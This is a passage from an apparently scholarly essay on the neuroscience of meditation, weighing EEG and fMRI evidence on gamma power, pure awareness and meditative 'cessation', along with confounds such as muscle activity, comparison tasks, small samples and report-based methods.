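For years, the best-known finding about meditators' brains was that they produce more gamma. In 2004, Antoine Lutz and colleagues recorded long-term Buddhist practitioners and found very strong gamma rhythms, between 25 and 42 cycles a second. *The Neuroscience of Religious and Spiritual Practices*, a 2026 systematic review, reports a correlation of 0.79 between hours of practice and the ratio of gamma to slower rhythms. Cahn, Delorme and Polich (2010) found more gamma over the back of the head during Vipassana meditation than during mind-wandering, whereas Boly and colleagues made almost the same comparison and found the opposite.

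These findings are compatible if the meditators were doing different things. The practitioners in the 2004 study were generating unconditional compassion. People practising Vipassana pay close attention to passing sensations, so they may well have more sensory content than someone daydreaming. Researchers who found high gamma in these practices were therefore not recording an empty mind, and knowing that someone is meditating isn't enough to predict whether gamma will rise or fall.

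However, training itself also affects gamma activity. *Increased Gamma Brainwave Amplitude Compared to Control in Three Different Meditation Traditions* (2017) reports stronger gamma between 60 and 110 Hz in meditators than in a control group. Among the meditators, gamma during deliberate mind-wandering correlated with meditation experience (*r* = 0.31). The correlation during meditation alone was weaker (*r* = 0.15), and the data were compatible with no correlation. *Simultaneous enhancement of stimulus-induced and stimulus-free gamma in open-eye meditators* describes long-term meditators whose brains responded to stimuli with stronger slow gamma even before they began meditating in the experiment. The difference may even persist in sleep. In *Experienced Mindfulness Meditators Exhibit Higher Parietal-Occipital EEG Gamma Activity during NREM Sleep*, Ferrarelli, Smith and colleagues (2013)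 report higher gamma during non-REM sleep in meditators who had practised for about 8,700 hours on average.

The usual remedy is to compare meditators with themselves, as Boly and colleagues did, so that differences between meditators and other people can't explain the result. But if meditators start with high gamma power, it may not be very low even after it falls. Suppose gamma power during daydreaming is 100 in ordinary people and 130 in meditators. If the meditators' power drops to 100 in pure presence, it matches that of an ordinary person daydreaming, which wouldn't indicate a silent cortex. Recording untrained people in the same conditions would show whether this is what happens.

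Part of the disagreement may also come from how researchers calculate gamma power. Besides rhythms, the brain produces an irregular background whose power falls as frequency rises, roughly as

*P*(*f*) = *A* / *f*<sup>χ</sup>,

where *A* sets the overall level and χ sets how steeply the power falls. Suppose χ drops from 1.2 to 1.0 while power at 10 cycles a second stays the same. Power at 40 cycles a second then rises by a factor of 4<sup>0.2</sup>, or about 32 per cent, without any gamma rhythm at all. The 2026 review describes a MEG study of monks in which both of the meditations they practised flattened this slope. In Nautilus' *Inside the Brains of Monks Who Have Meditated for 15,000 Hours*, an interview about research on monks, the gamma rhythms themselves turn out to have fallen once the researchers had separated out the background.

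A change of slope alone would not explain the pure presence result. If the background tilted around a middle frequency, delta and gamma would move in opposite directions, but Boly and colleagues found that both fell. A lower overall level, *A*, would fit better. It might reflect less neural activity, though it could have other causes.

### Transcendental Meditation and the comparison task

*Distilling the neurophenomenological signatures of pure awareness during Transcendental Meditation*, a 2025 preprint, reports brain recordings from 33 experienced TM practitioners and a matched control group who counted in their heads. Participants used Temporal Experience Tracing, in which people draw a curve showing how strong a feature of their experience was over the course of the session. The meditators reported more intense and more variable pure awareness than the controls. Years of practice made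 no difference.

The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish the conditions using many features of the EEG. For distinguishing TM from counting, the most useful features were the slope of the background and *temporal entropy*, which measures how unpredictable the signal is from moment to moment. Connections between areas were the least useful. For distinguishing TM from the same meditators' rest, the order was reversed. Slow rhythms linking different areas were the most useful, and entropy contributed very little.

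The preprint treats both results as parts of the signature of pure awareness, which would involve a diverse signal that slow rhythms keep stable. A simpler reading is that the entropy result mostly reflects the effect of counting, which is repetitive and holds attention to a narrow task. If counting lowers entropy, TM will look high in entropy by comparison, and so might an undemanding activity such as looking out of a window. Entropy hardly differed between TM and rest, which fits this reading. Counting also left traces in the EEG during the rest that followed, while TM left few. A third group that only rested would show whether TM or counting was the unusual condition.

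The entropy result is also strange because of what high entropy is supposed to feel like. Vivot and Tagliazucchi say in *Meditation Increases the Entropy of Brain Oscillatory Activity* that people experience high-entropy brain states as rich in content, so pure awareness should have low entropy. But the jhāna study also found a more diverse signal just when the senses seemed to fade. Perhaps entropy tracks alertness more than content. Or perhaps meditators in these states have more content than they notice, as IIT's supporters might say. We can't tell from the recordings which explanation is right, because the only evidence about the content is the meditators' own description.

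Mind-wandering is not a neutral comparison either, because it often involves thinking about oneself. *Tackling the Electro-Topography of the Selves Through the Sphere Model of Consciousness* cites evidence that gamma rises when people concentrate or think about themselves and falls in more relaxed meditation. In *Mindfulness-induced selflessness*, a 2013 MEG study, meditators quietened the *narrative self*, the running story about one's past and future, and this alone lowered gamma between 60 and 80 Hz. A person can do this and still hear birds and feel the floor. The drop in gamma from mind-wandering to pure presence might therefore come mainly from quietening the narrative self, whether or not other experiences had also stopped.

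### Arousal and muscles

People might simply have been more or less alert during pure presence than in the other conditions. Drowsiness does not explain the results well, because it typically brings more theta, and deeper sleep more delta, whereas slow waves fell in both the pure presence and the emptiness studies. High alertness would explain the drop in slow waves but not the drop in gamma. Hinterberger and colleagues note that stimulant drugs generally reduce slow rhythms but increase fast ones, so a meditator who was merely very alert should have less delta and more gamma.

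Still, low delta is weak evidence of what kind of experience someone is having. Hinterberger and colleagues mention a study in which smoking a cigarette lowered delta and theta. And if Metzinger is right that pure awareness represents alertness, then alertness is more than a confound to remove.

Muscle activity is a more troublesome confound for gamma. The muscles of the face, jaw, scalp and neck produce electrical activity at gamma frequencies, and on the scalp it can easily be stronger than the signal from the brain. People deep in meditation tend to relax these muscles, which lowers measured gamma even if the cortex is as active as before. Someone who frowns in concentration may seem to have a burst of gamma.

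A signal's location can help distinguish brain activity from muscle activity. Hinterberger and colleagues explain that muscle activity shows up mainly at the forehead, the temples and the back of the head near the neck, and much less over the central and parietal areas. The drop in gamma they found compared with the forehead task was central and parietal, so muscles are unlikely to explain it. The rise in gamma they found near the right temple is more suspect. They relate it to a region involved in sudden insight but admit that they can't explain why it should appear during emptiness, and a little jaw tension would be enough to produce it. For pure presence, a drop over the parietal cortex is more convincing than one at the lowest electrodes, which are close to the neck muscles.

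Muscle activity also spreads into frequencies well above those of most brain rhythms, so researchers can check whether power at those frequencies falls as much as gamma power does. Electrodes on the neck and jaw would measure muscle tension more directly. If gamma power still fell when muscle tension was equal, muscle relaxation could not be the reason.

### Technique and the active control

People usually reach pure awareness by using some method, and the brain activity involved in the method may be easier to detect than the awareness itself. Josipovic says that methods practised for many years can have "rather loud neural signatures". Attending to the body activates the insula and the somatosensory cortex, monitoring one's experience engages a network that detects what is important, and cultivating absorption globally deactivates the cortex.

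The last of these sounds a lot like the pure presence result. A sceptic could say that Boly and colleagues recorded the effects of deep absorption on the brain, whether or not the meditators experienced pure awareness. The comparison with mind-wandering during meditation doesn't rule this out, because a meditator whose mind is wandering has usually stopped applying the technique. Zen and Vajrayana meditators showed a similar pattern despite their different training, which is some evidence against the sceptic's explanation, but they could have reached the same kind of absorption by different methods.

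Some changes in brain activity seem to go with meditating in general. *The Neurodynamic Core of Meditation*, a 2026 preprint, finds stronger theta and alpha rhythms during meditation than during either rest or a task. The pattern was stable from one session to the next, held for guided and silent meditation, and did not depend on years of experience. Researchers who compared pure awareness only with rest or a task might mistake this pattern for a sign of pure awareness.

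The solution is an *active control*, in which the same people do something equally practised and demanding that lacks only the feature of interest. In a 2024 MEG study, the neuroscientist Fynn-Mathis Trautwein and colleagues used one with meditators who could dissolve the sense of a boundary between themselves and the world. Besides resting, the participants did a second meditation in which they kept this boundary. In a blog post about the study, Bownds (2026) also praises its micro-phenomenological interviews, held after the scan. The researchers used these interviews to identify the "full dissolvers", who had most completely lost the sense of agency, of a first-person perspective and of being located somewhere. They did this before looking at the brain data, so they could not choose the group that gave the best result.

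Compared with the active control, power fell in one narrow frequency range, with the largest drop at 27 cycles a second. The drop came from the posterior medial cortex, on the inner surface at the back of the brain, and from parietal areas at the sides. An earlier study of a single meditator had found the same frequency. *Self-specific processing in the meditating brain* also examined the sense of boundaries and found changes in beta rhythms in medial and lateral parietal areas.

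*Synergistic Correlates of Self-Dissolution in Meditation* compared rest with two meditations, one in which boundaries dissolved and an active control in which they stayed. In both meditations, the brain's signals were less predictable across wide areas than at rest, and more information passed between regions. Without the active control, the researchers could have attributed these global changes to the loss of boundaries. Only smaller, local reductions, for example in the posterior medial cortex, distinguished the two meditations.

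The beta result matters for interpreting pure presence, where gamma fell most consistently towards the back of the head. If losing the sense of being located somewhere is enough to reduce activity in part of that region, then reduced activity in the posterior cortex need not mean that all content has gone. The labels "beta" and "gamma" don't fully separate the two findings, because Hinterberger and colleagues counted everything from 24.5 cycles a second upwards as gamma and would have called a drop at 27 a drop in gamma. Researchers could test whether the two effects are related by recording the same meditators in both states and comparing the exact frequencies and locations.

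For pure awareness, a good active control would be the same technique, applied with the same skill and effort, on occasions when the state did not arise. Meditators can't fail to reach the state on request, but they often do fail, so researchers could record many sittings and compare those that led to pure awareness with those that led only to a calm, quiet mind. This would require frequent reports, and asking for them would pull people out of the deepest states. Reggente, Kothe and colleagues took a similar approach in *Decoding Depth of Meditation*, in which 34 expert Vipassana meditators rated their depth from 1 to 5 in two sessions, sometimes when prompted and sometimes of their own accord.

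### A drug in place of training

Almost everyone who reaches pure awareness in a laboratory has trained for years, which makes the effects of the state hard to separate from those of the training. In 2025, Christopher Timmermann and colleagues instead studied 5-MeO-DMT, a fast-acting psychedelic that leads some people without such training to describe similar experiences. Boly also considers some psychedelic experiences akin to pure presence.

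Inducing the experience with a drug removes the confound of training but introduces others. The drug acts on receptors throughout the brain and can change heart rate, breathing and muscle tension, all of which affect an EEG. Comparing the drug with a placebo would mix these effects with those of the experience. It would be better to compare people who took the same dose but had different experiences, although they might also have absorbed or broken down the drug at different rates.

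Drug studies and meditation studies are most useful together because their main confounds differ. A brain change that appeared in both would be hard to attribute to either the drug or the training. One candidate is *criticality*, a balance between order and chaos in brain activity. The jhāna preprint proposes it as a marker of minimal content, and Josipovic notes that psychedelics increase it too. But psychedelics also cause highly complex visions. If criticality rises during those as well, it can't be specific to experience with almost no content. Josipovic adds that psychedelics disorganise activity within brain networks in a way that nondual awareness usually does not, so similar reports could come from different brain states.

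### Josipovic's criterion

Josipovic argues that even a perfectly controlled study of pure awareness could misidentify its neural correlate. He holds that nondual awareness can be present in silence or during a busy day, so its neural correlate should be much the same in both. A pattern that appears when a meditator is absorbed with no other content, but not when the same awareness accompanies ordinary sights and sounds, most likely reflects the amount or type of content, or the level of arousal.

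The criterion is easier to apply when written out. Let *S* be some measure of brain activity, such as gamma power. Researchers would need to estimate two differences:

*D*<sub>empty</sub> = *S*(awareness evident, little content) − *S*(awareness not evident, little content)

*D*<sub>full</sub> = *S*(awareness evident, ordinary content) − *S*(awareness not evident, ordinary content)

A true correlate of pure awareness should show a clear change of roughly the same size and direction in absorption and in nondual awareness during everyday activity. Gamma would fail as a correlate if it fell by 30 units in absorption but didn't change when nondual awareness arose while someone was washing the dishes.

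None of these studies meets the criterion. The pure presence study comes closest to testing it because its comparisons included open presence, a meditation that allows whatever appears. Gamma power was lower in pure presence than in open presence, which rules it out as the correlate of nondual awareness if that awareness was evident in both. If it was evident only in pure presence, the comparison does not test the criterion. The researchers would need a way to find out which was the case.

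In the emptiness study, the EEG was the same during emptiness and the energy stream. This resembles the constancy Josipovic asks for, but nobody established that participants were in nondual awareness during either task, and the EEG could also have been the same because neither task had much effect on it. The TM researchers did not record practitioners who had pure awareness during everyday activity, and the features that best identified TM depended on what it was compared with. Trautwein and colleagues isolated the loss of a boundary, which is only part of what Josipovic means by nondual awareness.

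The condition with little content and no evident awareness is the hardest to find an example of. Dreamless sleep is an imperfect example because it also changes arousal. Josipovic's candidate would be the deep mental silence that people mistake for pure awareness, but researchers would then have to distinguish the two using reports that may be almost identical. He also suspects that current imaging is too crude to detect the neural correlate of pure awareness, and warns that a signal that stays the same across conditions is hard to distinguish from the body's background noise.

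Someone who doubts that consciousness is a single thing present in all experience has less reason to accept the criterion. The simplest experience and a rich one might have different neural bases, in which case a pattern found only in absorption could still be a valid correlate of that absorption. The isolation argument depends on the criterion, but the counterexample argument would need recordings only from absorption, if researchers could be sure the person was conscious.

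## Reports of a gap in experience

Some meditators report cessation, a complete gap in experience. While pure awareness could test theories by showing that some feature is not necessary for consciousness, cessation could show that a feature is not sufficient, if that feature was present while the meditator was unconscious.

Mistaking pure awareness for cessation, or cessation for pure awareness, would undermine the arguments based on both. If a meditator lost consciousness for ten minutes but reported pure awareness, researchers would wrongly conclude that consciousness doesn't require whatever the unconscious brain lacked. If a meditator was conscious for ten minutes but forgot it and reported cessation, researchers would wrongly conclude that the brain activity during that time isn't enough for consciousness.

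### What meditators mean by cessation

Laukkonen, Sacchet and colleagues (2023), in *Cessations of consciousness in meditation*, distinguish two kinds of gap. *Nirodha* lasts milliseconds or seconds and can happen spontaneously in deep meditation. *Nirodha samāpatti*, which researchers now call *extended cessation*, is deliberate. The meditator decides beforehand how long it should last, usually passes through the jhānas, and then loses consciousness for that time. According to Buddhist texts, it can last up to seven days, and even pain will not wake the meditator early. Practitioners describe a cool body and barely perceptible breathing, but Laukkonen and colleagues did not find these changes in a 90-minute session they recorded.

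They say that pure awareness may come before or after a cessation but never during it. This claim is partly a matter of definition. Yang, Kadambi and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation*, explain that in early Buddhist psychology every conscious moment includes feeling and perception. A state without either is therefore unconscious, whereas Metzinger could treat it as a candidate for MPE. A meditator trained in this tradition and a follower of Advaita, which holds that awareness never lapses, might give opposite reports of the same fifteen minutes.

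### Thirty-seven brief gaps

The most detailed evidence on brief cessations comes from one meditation teacher, Daniel Ingram, who had practised for an estimated 23,110 hours. Chowdhury, van Lutterveld and colleagues (2023), in *Investigation of advanced mindfulness meditation “cessation” experiences using EEG spectral analysis*, recorded his EEG in 29 sessions between November 2019 and March 2020. Ingram is also a co-author and had given money to the research programme that ran the study.

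Chowdhury and colleagues located the cessations by the involuntary eye blink, with some fluttering, that accompanied them. Ingram and another author reviewed the recordings separately and marked the same blinks. In one session, Ingram also pressed a button after each of seven cessations. The presses came a median of 3.6 seconds after the blink, so the cessations were short. He did not do this in the other sessions because waiting to respond could have disturbed the meditation. The blink gives the time of an event, but only Ingram could identify that event as a cessation.

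After each session, he graded the events, giving an A when the setup, entrance, cessation, exit and afterglow were all clear. He gave this grade to 46 of 69 events, and 37 of those were usable and far enough from other cessations and from the ends of the session. Chowdhury and colleagues compared these 37 with 27 stretches of the same sessions, each centred at least 160 seconds from any cessation.

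About 40 seconds before the blink, alpha power, the strength of rhythms between 8 and 13 cycles a second, was already lower than in the comparison stretches. The drop began over the back of the head and spread. Alpha power was lowest just after the cessation and recovered over the next 40 seconds. Theta power rose slightly beforehand. Delta power did not differ, so there was no sign that Ingram was falling asleep.

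It is less clear whether these changes are related to losing consciousness. The blink distorted the EEG, so Chowdhury and colleagues left out about three seconds on either side of it, which removed most of a gap that lasts only a few seconds. Their results mainly describe the periods before and after the cessation, when Ingram says he was conscious. Opening the eyes also lowers alpha, but it can't explain a drop that starts 40 seconds earlier. Visual imagery might explain the early drop, since Ingram sometimes sees rotating objects or moving landscapes in the run-up to a cessation, and in 13 of the sessions he was practising a meditation on inner visual sensations.

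Van Lutterveld, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Neurophenomenological Investigation of Mindfulness Meditation “Cessation” Experiences Using EEG Network Analysis*, found that alpha rhythms in different parts of the head also became less synchronised over roughly the last 20 seconds. Two years later, van Lutterveld, Cahaly and colleagues (2026), in *Brain criticality and advanced meditation “cessation” events*, tried to look inside the gap itself by filtering the blink out of 29 events. They measured how strongly the signal's fluctuations persist. If *F*(*n*) is the typical size of the fluctuations in a window of length *n*, then

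*F*(*n*) ∝ *n*<sup>α</sup>,

where α is 0.5 for random noise and approaches 1 when fluctuations have long-lasting effects. They expected α to rise because an earlier study had found that it rises under anaesthesia. On average it was 0.86 in the two seconds before the blink, 0.81 around it, and 0.96 in the next two seconds, when Ingram was probably in the gap.

But α began to rise about 11 seconds before the blink and stayed high until about 24 seconds after it, long after Ingram had regained consciousness. A high α therefore does not distinguish the gap from the conscious moments around it. The figures for the gap also depend on how well the filter removed the blink.

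### Extended cessation in the scanner

An extended cessation gives researchers minutes of data instead of seconds. The first fMRI study of one, *Endogenous suspension and reset of consciousness* (Yang, Kadambi and colleagues, 2025), appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in a narrower form as a journal article in November 2026. Three men aged 32, 46 and 66, with at least 15,000, 9,000 and 35,000 hours of practice respectively, lay in a 7-tesla scanner, which is powerful enough to show small structures in the brainstem. Each man attempted cessation in three runs of about 15 minutes. For comparison, they silently recounted recent events or counted down from 10,000 in fives, for eight minutes at a time. Yang and colleagues did not use ordinary rest as a comparison because experienced meditators may slip into meditation when they have nothing to do.

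This is a reasonable worry, but both comparison tasks involve effort and silent speech. Many of the differences between cessation and counting would also appear if someone just lay still with a quiet mind. The cessation runs also always came after all the other scans.

The timing is uncertain too. According to the preprint, the researchers did not try to mark when cessation began, because some participants had said they could not report it. According to the article, all three participants pressed a button when they began to incline towards cessation, and later said that cessation had followed within seconds. Yang and colleagues discarded the first minute after this press and the last minute before the participant signalled the end. The recording still does not show whether consciousness stopped or, if it did, when.

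The article relies on *regional homogeneity*, which measures how closely the signals in a cube of 27 neighbouring points rise and fall together. Homogeneity was higher during cessation than during the comparison tasks in the left visual cortex, other posterior areas, the right dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, and brainstem nuclei that help regulate the body. It was lower in the left insula, the orbitofrontal and ventral prefrontal cortex, the hippocampus, and brainstem nuclei involved in orienting and motivation.

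In the preprint, Yang and colleagues treat homogeneity as an index of brain activity. In the article, they warn against doing so, though they still describe the results as increases and decreases in activity. The warning is correct because twenty-seven points can fluctuate in unison even when they barely fluctuate, so high homogeneity in the visual cortex doesn't show high activity there.

The preprint also reports weaker connections between the brainstem and the cortex and between large cortical networks. It further reports that the two ends of the *principal gradient* moved further apart during cessation. This gradient is a scale that places areas with similar connections close together, with sensory and motor areas at one end and areas involved in memory and thinking about oneself at the other.

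### Do the results challenge GNWT and IIT?

In the preprint, Yang and colleagues say that their findings challenge predictions of GNWT and IIT and support active inference. In the article, they rightly retreat from these claims, saying that they are not testing any single theory and that the results are broadly compatible with both GNWT and active inference.

They wrote the predictions themselves, citing general literature on each theory. They do not report that supporters of GNWT or IIT agreed in advance on the predictions for cessation, as supporters of both theories did on the predictions for the Cogitate study.

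The prediction for GNWT was that long-range connections and feedback would collapse when consciousness stopped. This is close to what the theory's supporters believe, since Dehaene co-wrote the review that the article cites for it. The weaker long-range connections fit the prediction. Yang and colleagues count the continued engagement of visual areas as a constraint on the theory, but GNWT has always allowed a great deal of unconscious processing in sensory areas. Evidence that the brain was still broadcasting something during the gap would be a real problem for the theory.

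The prediction from IIT was that the brain's networks would become less differentiated during cessation. Yang and colleagues add that in anaesthesia and brain injury this often appears as a flattened principal gradient, whereas in cessation the gradient stretched. Linking lower differentiation to a flatter gradient is an auxiliary assumption, because the gradient is calculated from correlations between areas, while IIT is about how parts of the brain can affect one another.

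The stretched gradient may even fit IIT. Yang and colleagues interpret it as excessive segregation between sensory and higher areas, and a system that separates into parts becomes less integrated. For example, if two units each copy their own previous state, each makes one bit of difference to its own future but none to the other unit. Cutting every connection between them would change nothing, so according to IIT the pair as a whole is not conscious.

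The prediction from active inference was that the brain would give sensory signals less weight by gating them in the thalamus. The scans do not measure this weighting. Homogeneity fell in parts of the thalamus, which fits the prediction, but it rose in the visual cortex, which could just as easily count against it. Yang and colleagues suggest that visual areas may become more synchronised when higher areas stop influencing them, but admit that this is speculative. The senior author, Matthew Sacchet, was also an advocate of active inference, having already helped to write an account of cessation based on it.

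#### Complexity without consciousness?

Measurements of Lempel–Ziv complexity pose a different challenge to IIT. This measure roughly counts the distinct patterns in a signal, and it falls under anaesthesia. *Neural complexity and extended cessations* (Shinozuka and Sacchet, 2025) used EEG and MEG recordings of three meditators and found no significant difference in complexity between cessation and two control tasks. A preprint on five meditators, *Neuroelectrophysiological correlates of extended cessation of consciousness in advanced meditators*, reports lower alpha power and a tendency towards higher complexity. It concludes that complexity is not sufficient for consciousness.

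That follows only if the meditators were unconscious, and someone who trusts complexity as a marker could reason in the opposite direction. Suppose this person is initially 80 per cent sure that a meditator in cessation is unconscious, and thinks that complexity is high in 90 per cent of conscious states and 10 per cent of unconscious ones. After seeing high complexity, the probability that the meditator was unconscious is

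(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

A meditator who reports a gap in experience was probably conscious during it and forgot. *Meditative absorption shifts brain dynamics toward criticality* makes this more plausible, because it reports diverse signals in jhāna from meditators who were conscious. A forgotten absorption might produce much the same recording as a cessation.

### Three readings of "there was nothing"

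A meditator who says "there was nothing" may have had no experience, an experience the brain did not store, or one it stored but the meditator can't describe.

The Essentia Foundation's *When even awareness stops* (2024) defends the second reading. The foundation promotes the view that reality is fundamentally mental, so it has an interest in showing that consciousness doesn't stop, but its main point is sound. A report of a gap shows only that the person does not remember being conscious. Under general anaesthesia, one of the drugs is given to prevent memories, so a patient's lack of memories doesn't show that they were unconscious. The foundation's other argument, that an unconscious meditator would not know when to come back, is less convincing, because people can wake from sleep at about the time they intended. Yang and colleagues accept that nobody knows how an intention could end a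 cessation.

Lower homogeneity in the hippocampus does not clearly favour the second reading, even though the hippocampus helps to store memories. One of the comparison tasks was recalling recent events, which uses the hippocampus heavily, so the difference may reflect that task. The preprint's original analysis also gave mixed results, with lower homogeneity in the right hippocampus and higher in the left.

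Ingram's grading system is a reason to take the third reading seriously. He had to judge whether the cessation itself was clear. If he experienced nothing during it, it is hard to see how he could judge this, except from what he experienced just before and after. Van Lutterveld and colleagues wrote in 2024 that expert practitioners often report "a momentary awareness of the extinction of experience". Taken literally, this phrase describes a brief experience that the person remembers.

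Ordinary lapses raise the same problem. *Mind-blanking* proposes that people's minds sometimes go blank, a state with no conscious content that differs from mind-wandering, and presents seven experiments as evidence. But people who report a blank may instead have forgotten a thought or been unable to say what it was.

| Theory | If there was no experience | If the experience was not stored | If it was stored but can't be described |
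|---|---|---|---|
| GNWT | The brain broadcast nothing, though sensory areas may have stayed active | The brain broadcast something, but memory did not keep it | The person lacks the words, but should be able to use the information in other ways |
| Higher-order theory | No higher-order state occurred, even if first-order states did | A higher-order state occurred and left no memory | The higher-order state involved no concept that the person can name |
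| Representationalism | No specific implication | The experience represented something | It represented something without concepts |
| Recurrent processing theory | Feedback loops in sensory areas had stopped | Loops may have continued, since experience does not require memory | Loops may have continued, since experience does not require report |
| IIT | The cortex had lost its integration | The cortex was still integrated | The experience had a structure that words do not capture |
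| Tonic alertness hypothesis | The brain had stopped modelling its alertness | This could be MPE without a memory of it | This could be MPE without words for it |
| Prest and Berryman's account | Precision had fallen too low at every level | The meditator reached minimal experience but went no further | The meditator reached minimal experience but went no further |

Every theory is compatible with every reading, so researchers can't test any of them with the report alone. They could test them with a report and a recording together if they knew which reading was correct. A complex response to a magnetic pulse during a real absence of experience would be a serious problem for IIT, and active feedback loops in the visual cortex would be a serious problem for recurrent processing theory. Supporters of either theory could avoid the problem by adopting the second reading. This is especially easy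 for Lamme, who already thinks that people have experiences they can't report. It is harder for supporters of GNWT, because broadcasting makes information available to memory. They would have to explain why a healthy brain broadcast information for a quarter of an hour and stored none of it.

The third reading is the easiest to test. If something was stored, meditators should be able to tell a cessation from a dreamless nap of the same length, even if they can't say how. Researchers would need to keep them from using the clarity they feel afterwards as a clue.

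### Small samples and participants' own claims

Large amounts of data from one person can't show whether that person is typical. Suppose the true effect of cessation varies between people with variance *τ*², and single minutes vary within a person with variance *σ*². With *n* people and *m* independent minutes from each, the variance of the estimated average effect is

*τ*²/*n* + *σ*²/(*nm*).

Yang and colleagues divided their recordings into one-minute segments and had up to about 39 minutes of cessation per person. If the variance between people (*τ*²) is 1 and the variance between minutes within a person (*σ*²) is 4, the mean for three people with 39 minutes each has a variance of about 0.37. Doubling the minutes would reduce this only to 0.35, whereas doubling the people would reduce it to 0.18. More minutes help even less in practice, because neighbouring minutes resemble each other.

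The three men seemed to differ. When Yang and colleagues analysed them separately, some changes in subcortical and higher cortical areas went in the opposite direction in the oldest participant, who had his own method of entering cessation. The main statistical model allowed baselines to vary between people and runs but assumed that cessation had the same effect on everyone.

All of these participants qualified by saying that they could reach the state. If Ingram misunderstands what happens to him in these moments, recording 37 of them doesn't help, because each could be an example of the same misunderstanding. He and the three men in the scanner had also practised within, or drawn on, traditions that treat cessation as a high attainment, which gives them a reason to interpret an ambiguous blank as cessation.

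The questionnaire in the fMRI study is poor evidence that experience was absent in a particular run. It asked how participants typically practise and experience cessation, and two of the three completed it after data collection had formally ended. An interview immediately after each run, about that run alone, would have been better.

### Cessation and pure awareness in the same people

Yang and colleagues recommend recording cessation, deep absorption and nondual awareness in the same people. Their own participants would be well suited to this, because at least two of the three approach cessation through absorptions in which content shrinks to a minimum, and all three describe objectless awareness as they come out. A single sitting may therefore contain minimal experience, then a gap, then minimal experience again. A meditator who remembered mainly the exit might describe the whole sitting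 as pure awareness. The afterglow in Borghardt's account raised the same risk.

Existing recordings can't show whether pure presence and cessation differ in the brain. The low gamma power in pure presence and the low alpha power in cessation come from different people, with different equipment and comparison tasks. Recording both states in the same meditators, in random order, would remove these confounds. The researchers analysing the data should not know which state the meditator reported.

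If researchers could not tell the recordings apart, even with sensitive measures, that would make it more likely that meditators are describing one state in two ways. If they could, the theories imply that the recordings should differ in different ways. On GNWT, any information about alertness in prefrontal areas should disappear in cessation. On IIT, the brain's response to a magnetic pulse should become simple. Laukkonen and colleagues speculate that the brain stops expecting to be alert in cessation, which would mean that any sign of it modelling its alertness should disappear.

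A difference would still not prove that the meditators were conscious in one state and unconscious in the other. It could reflect memory, if they were conscious in both but stored only one of the experiences. Recording the same people in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia would help, because cessation should share with these states some features that pure awareness lacks. Laukkonen and colleagues found that one meditator's alpha synchrony was lower in extended cessation than in waking rest or a short nap. They did not include pure awareness, so the low synchrony could reflect lost consciousness or just deep meditation.

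## Behavioural experiments

Most researchers who compare conscious with unconscious processing study ordinary perception rather than cessation. They show a picture so briefly or faintly that a person sees it on only about half the trials. They sort the trials by whether the person reports seeing it, then subtract the average brain response to unseen pictures from the average response to seen ones. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) traces this *contrastive approach* to the psychologist Bernard Baars. Because the picture is the same every time, the difference should reflect consciousness.

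However, people also do more with a picture they have seen than with one they have not, such as reporting it, and their brains usually registered it more strongly. Brain activity due to either difference could be mistaken for the neural correlate of consciousness. This matters for MPE because the theories' predictions about meditators come largely from such experiments. If a brain wave accompanies reporting, it should be missing in a meditator who is reporting nothing, whether or not the meditator is conscious.

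### The report confound

To report a picture, a person has to categorise it, keep the answer in mind and prepare a movement. These steps use memory, attention and decision-making, and much of this processing involves the front of the brain, where some of the activity needed for consciousness occurs according to GNWT and higher-order theory.

The best-known dispute is about the *P3b*, a positive EEG wave that is largest over the parietal scalp, roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds after a stimulus. Supporters of GNWT have treated it as a signature of broadcasting. The psychologist Michael Pitts and his colleagues tested whether it reflects seeing a stimulus or doing a task with it. *Answering questions about consciousness by modeling perception as covert behavior* describes an experiment in which people watched for dimming discs while a field of short lines kept changing in the middle of the screen.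 Occasionally, some of the lines formed a square, which nobody had mentioned to them. People who later said with some confidence that they had seen the square showed an extra brain response to it. But signs of frontal activity appeared only in later blocks, when the square had become part of the task.

The P3b behaved similarly in work by the same group. It was strong when people saw a stimulus they had to respond to and absent when they saw an irrelevant one. *Neural Correlates of Conscious Motion Perception* points out that participants said whether they had seen the irrelevant stimuli only after a block of 600 trials, which weakens this evidence. Memory can therefore be a problem in vision experiments too, since these participants were recalling something unimportant from, on average, more than five minutes earlier.

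Seeing the irrelevant stimuli less vividly does not explain why the P3b disappears. Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022), in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, found that experience was degraded when people did not have to report. But in a second experiment, degrading the experience did not change the size of the P3b.

### No-report experiments and the bored monkey

In a *no-report* experiment, researchers replace the report with some other sign of what a person sees. Binocular rivalry, in which experience alternates between the two eyes' images, is well suited to this. If the images are stripes drifting in opposite directions, the person's eyes slowly follow whichever motion the person sees, then jerk back. *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It* (Block, 2019) describes a study in which researchers first checked these eye movements against people's reports, then scanned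 people while they only watched. Without reports, the differences in prefrontal areas were minor compared with those in temporal and parietal areas.

Electrodes inside the brain are more sensitive than a scanner. Other researchers used them in monkeys and found that the prefrontal cortex does carry information about which stripes the animal sees, even when the animal doesn't report what it sees.

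Block argues that this still does not show that the prefrontal cortex contributes to seeing. The monkeys watch stripes for hours and only have to keep their eyes still. A bored monkey may well think about the stripes, and its thoughts will change whenever the stripes do, so the electrodes could be picking up those thoughts. Block therefore wants experiments that remove the report and also prevent thoughts from changing along with the experience.

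Block finds an example in a study by Jan Brascamp and colleagues. Each eye saw a different pattern of moving dots, and all the dots changed direction every 300 milliseconds. When the two patterns had different colours, people noticed when their experience switched from one eye's pattern to the other's. When the colours matched, they could not tell these switches from the constant changes of direction, so the switches gave them nothing in particular to think about. In this case, functional MRI found no prefrontal difference. Block takes this as some support for sensory theories, but admits that functional MRI may be too coarse to detect such a small change.

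Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, conclude that removing the need to report greatly reduces prefrontal activity, but that most studies still link some parts of the prefrontal cortex, such as the inferior frontal cortex, to conscious vision. These findings are a problem for versions of GNWT that require widespread activity and for the claim that sensory areas are enough.

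Schlicht (2018), in *A methodological dilemma for investigating consciousness empirically*, doubts that researchers can escape the confound. If they rely on reports, they may mistake cognition for consciousness. Eye movements and other bodily signs might also occur without experience, so researchers who rely on them instead may mistake unconscious processing for consciousness. The dilemma is serious, but researchers can still learn something by combining methods that go wrong in different ways.

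### Meditators with and without a task

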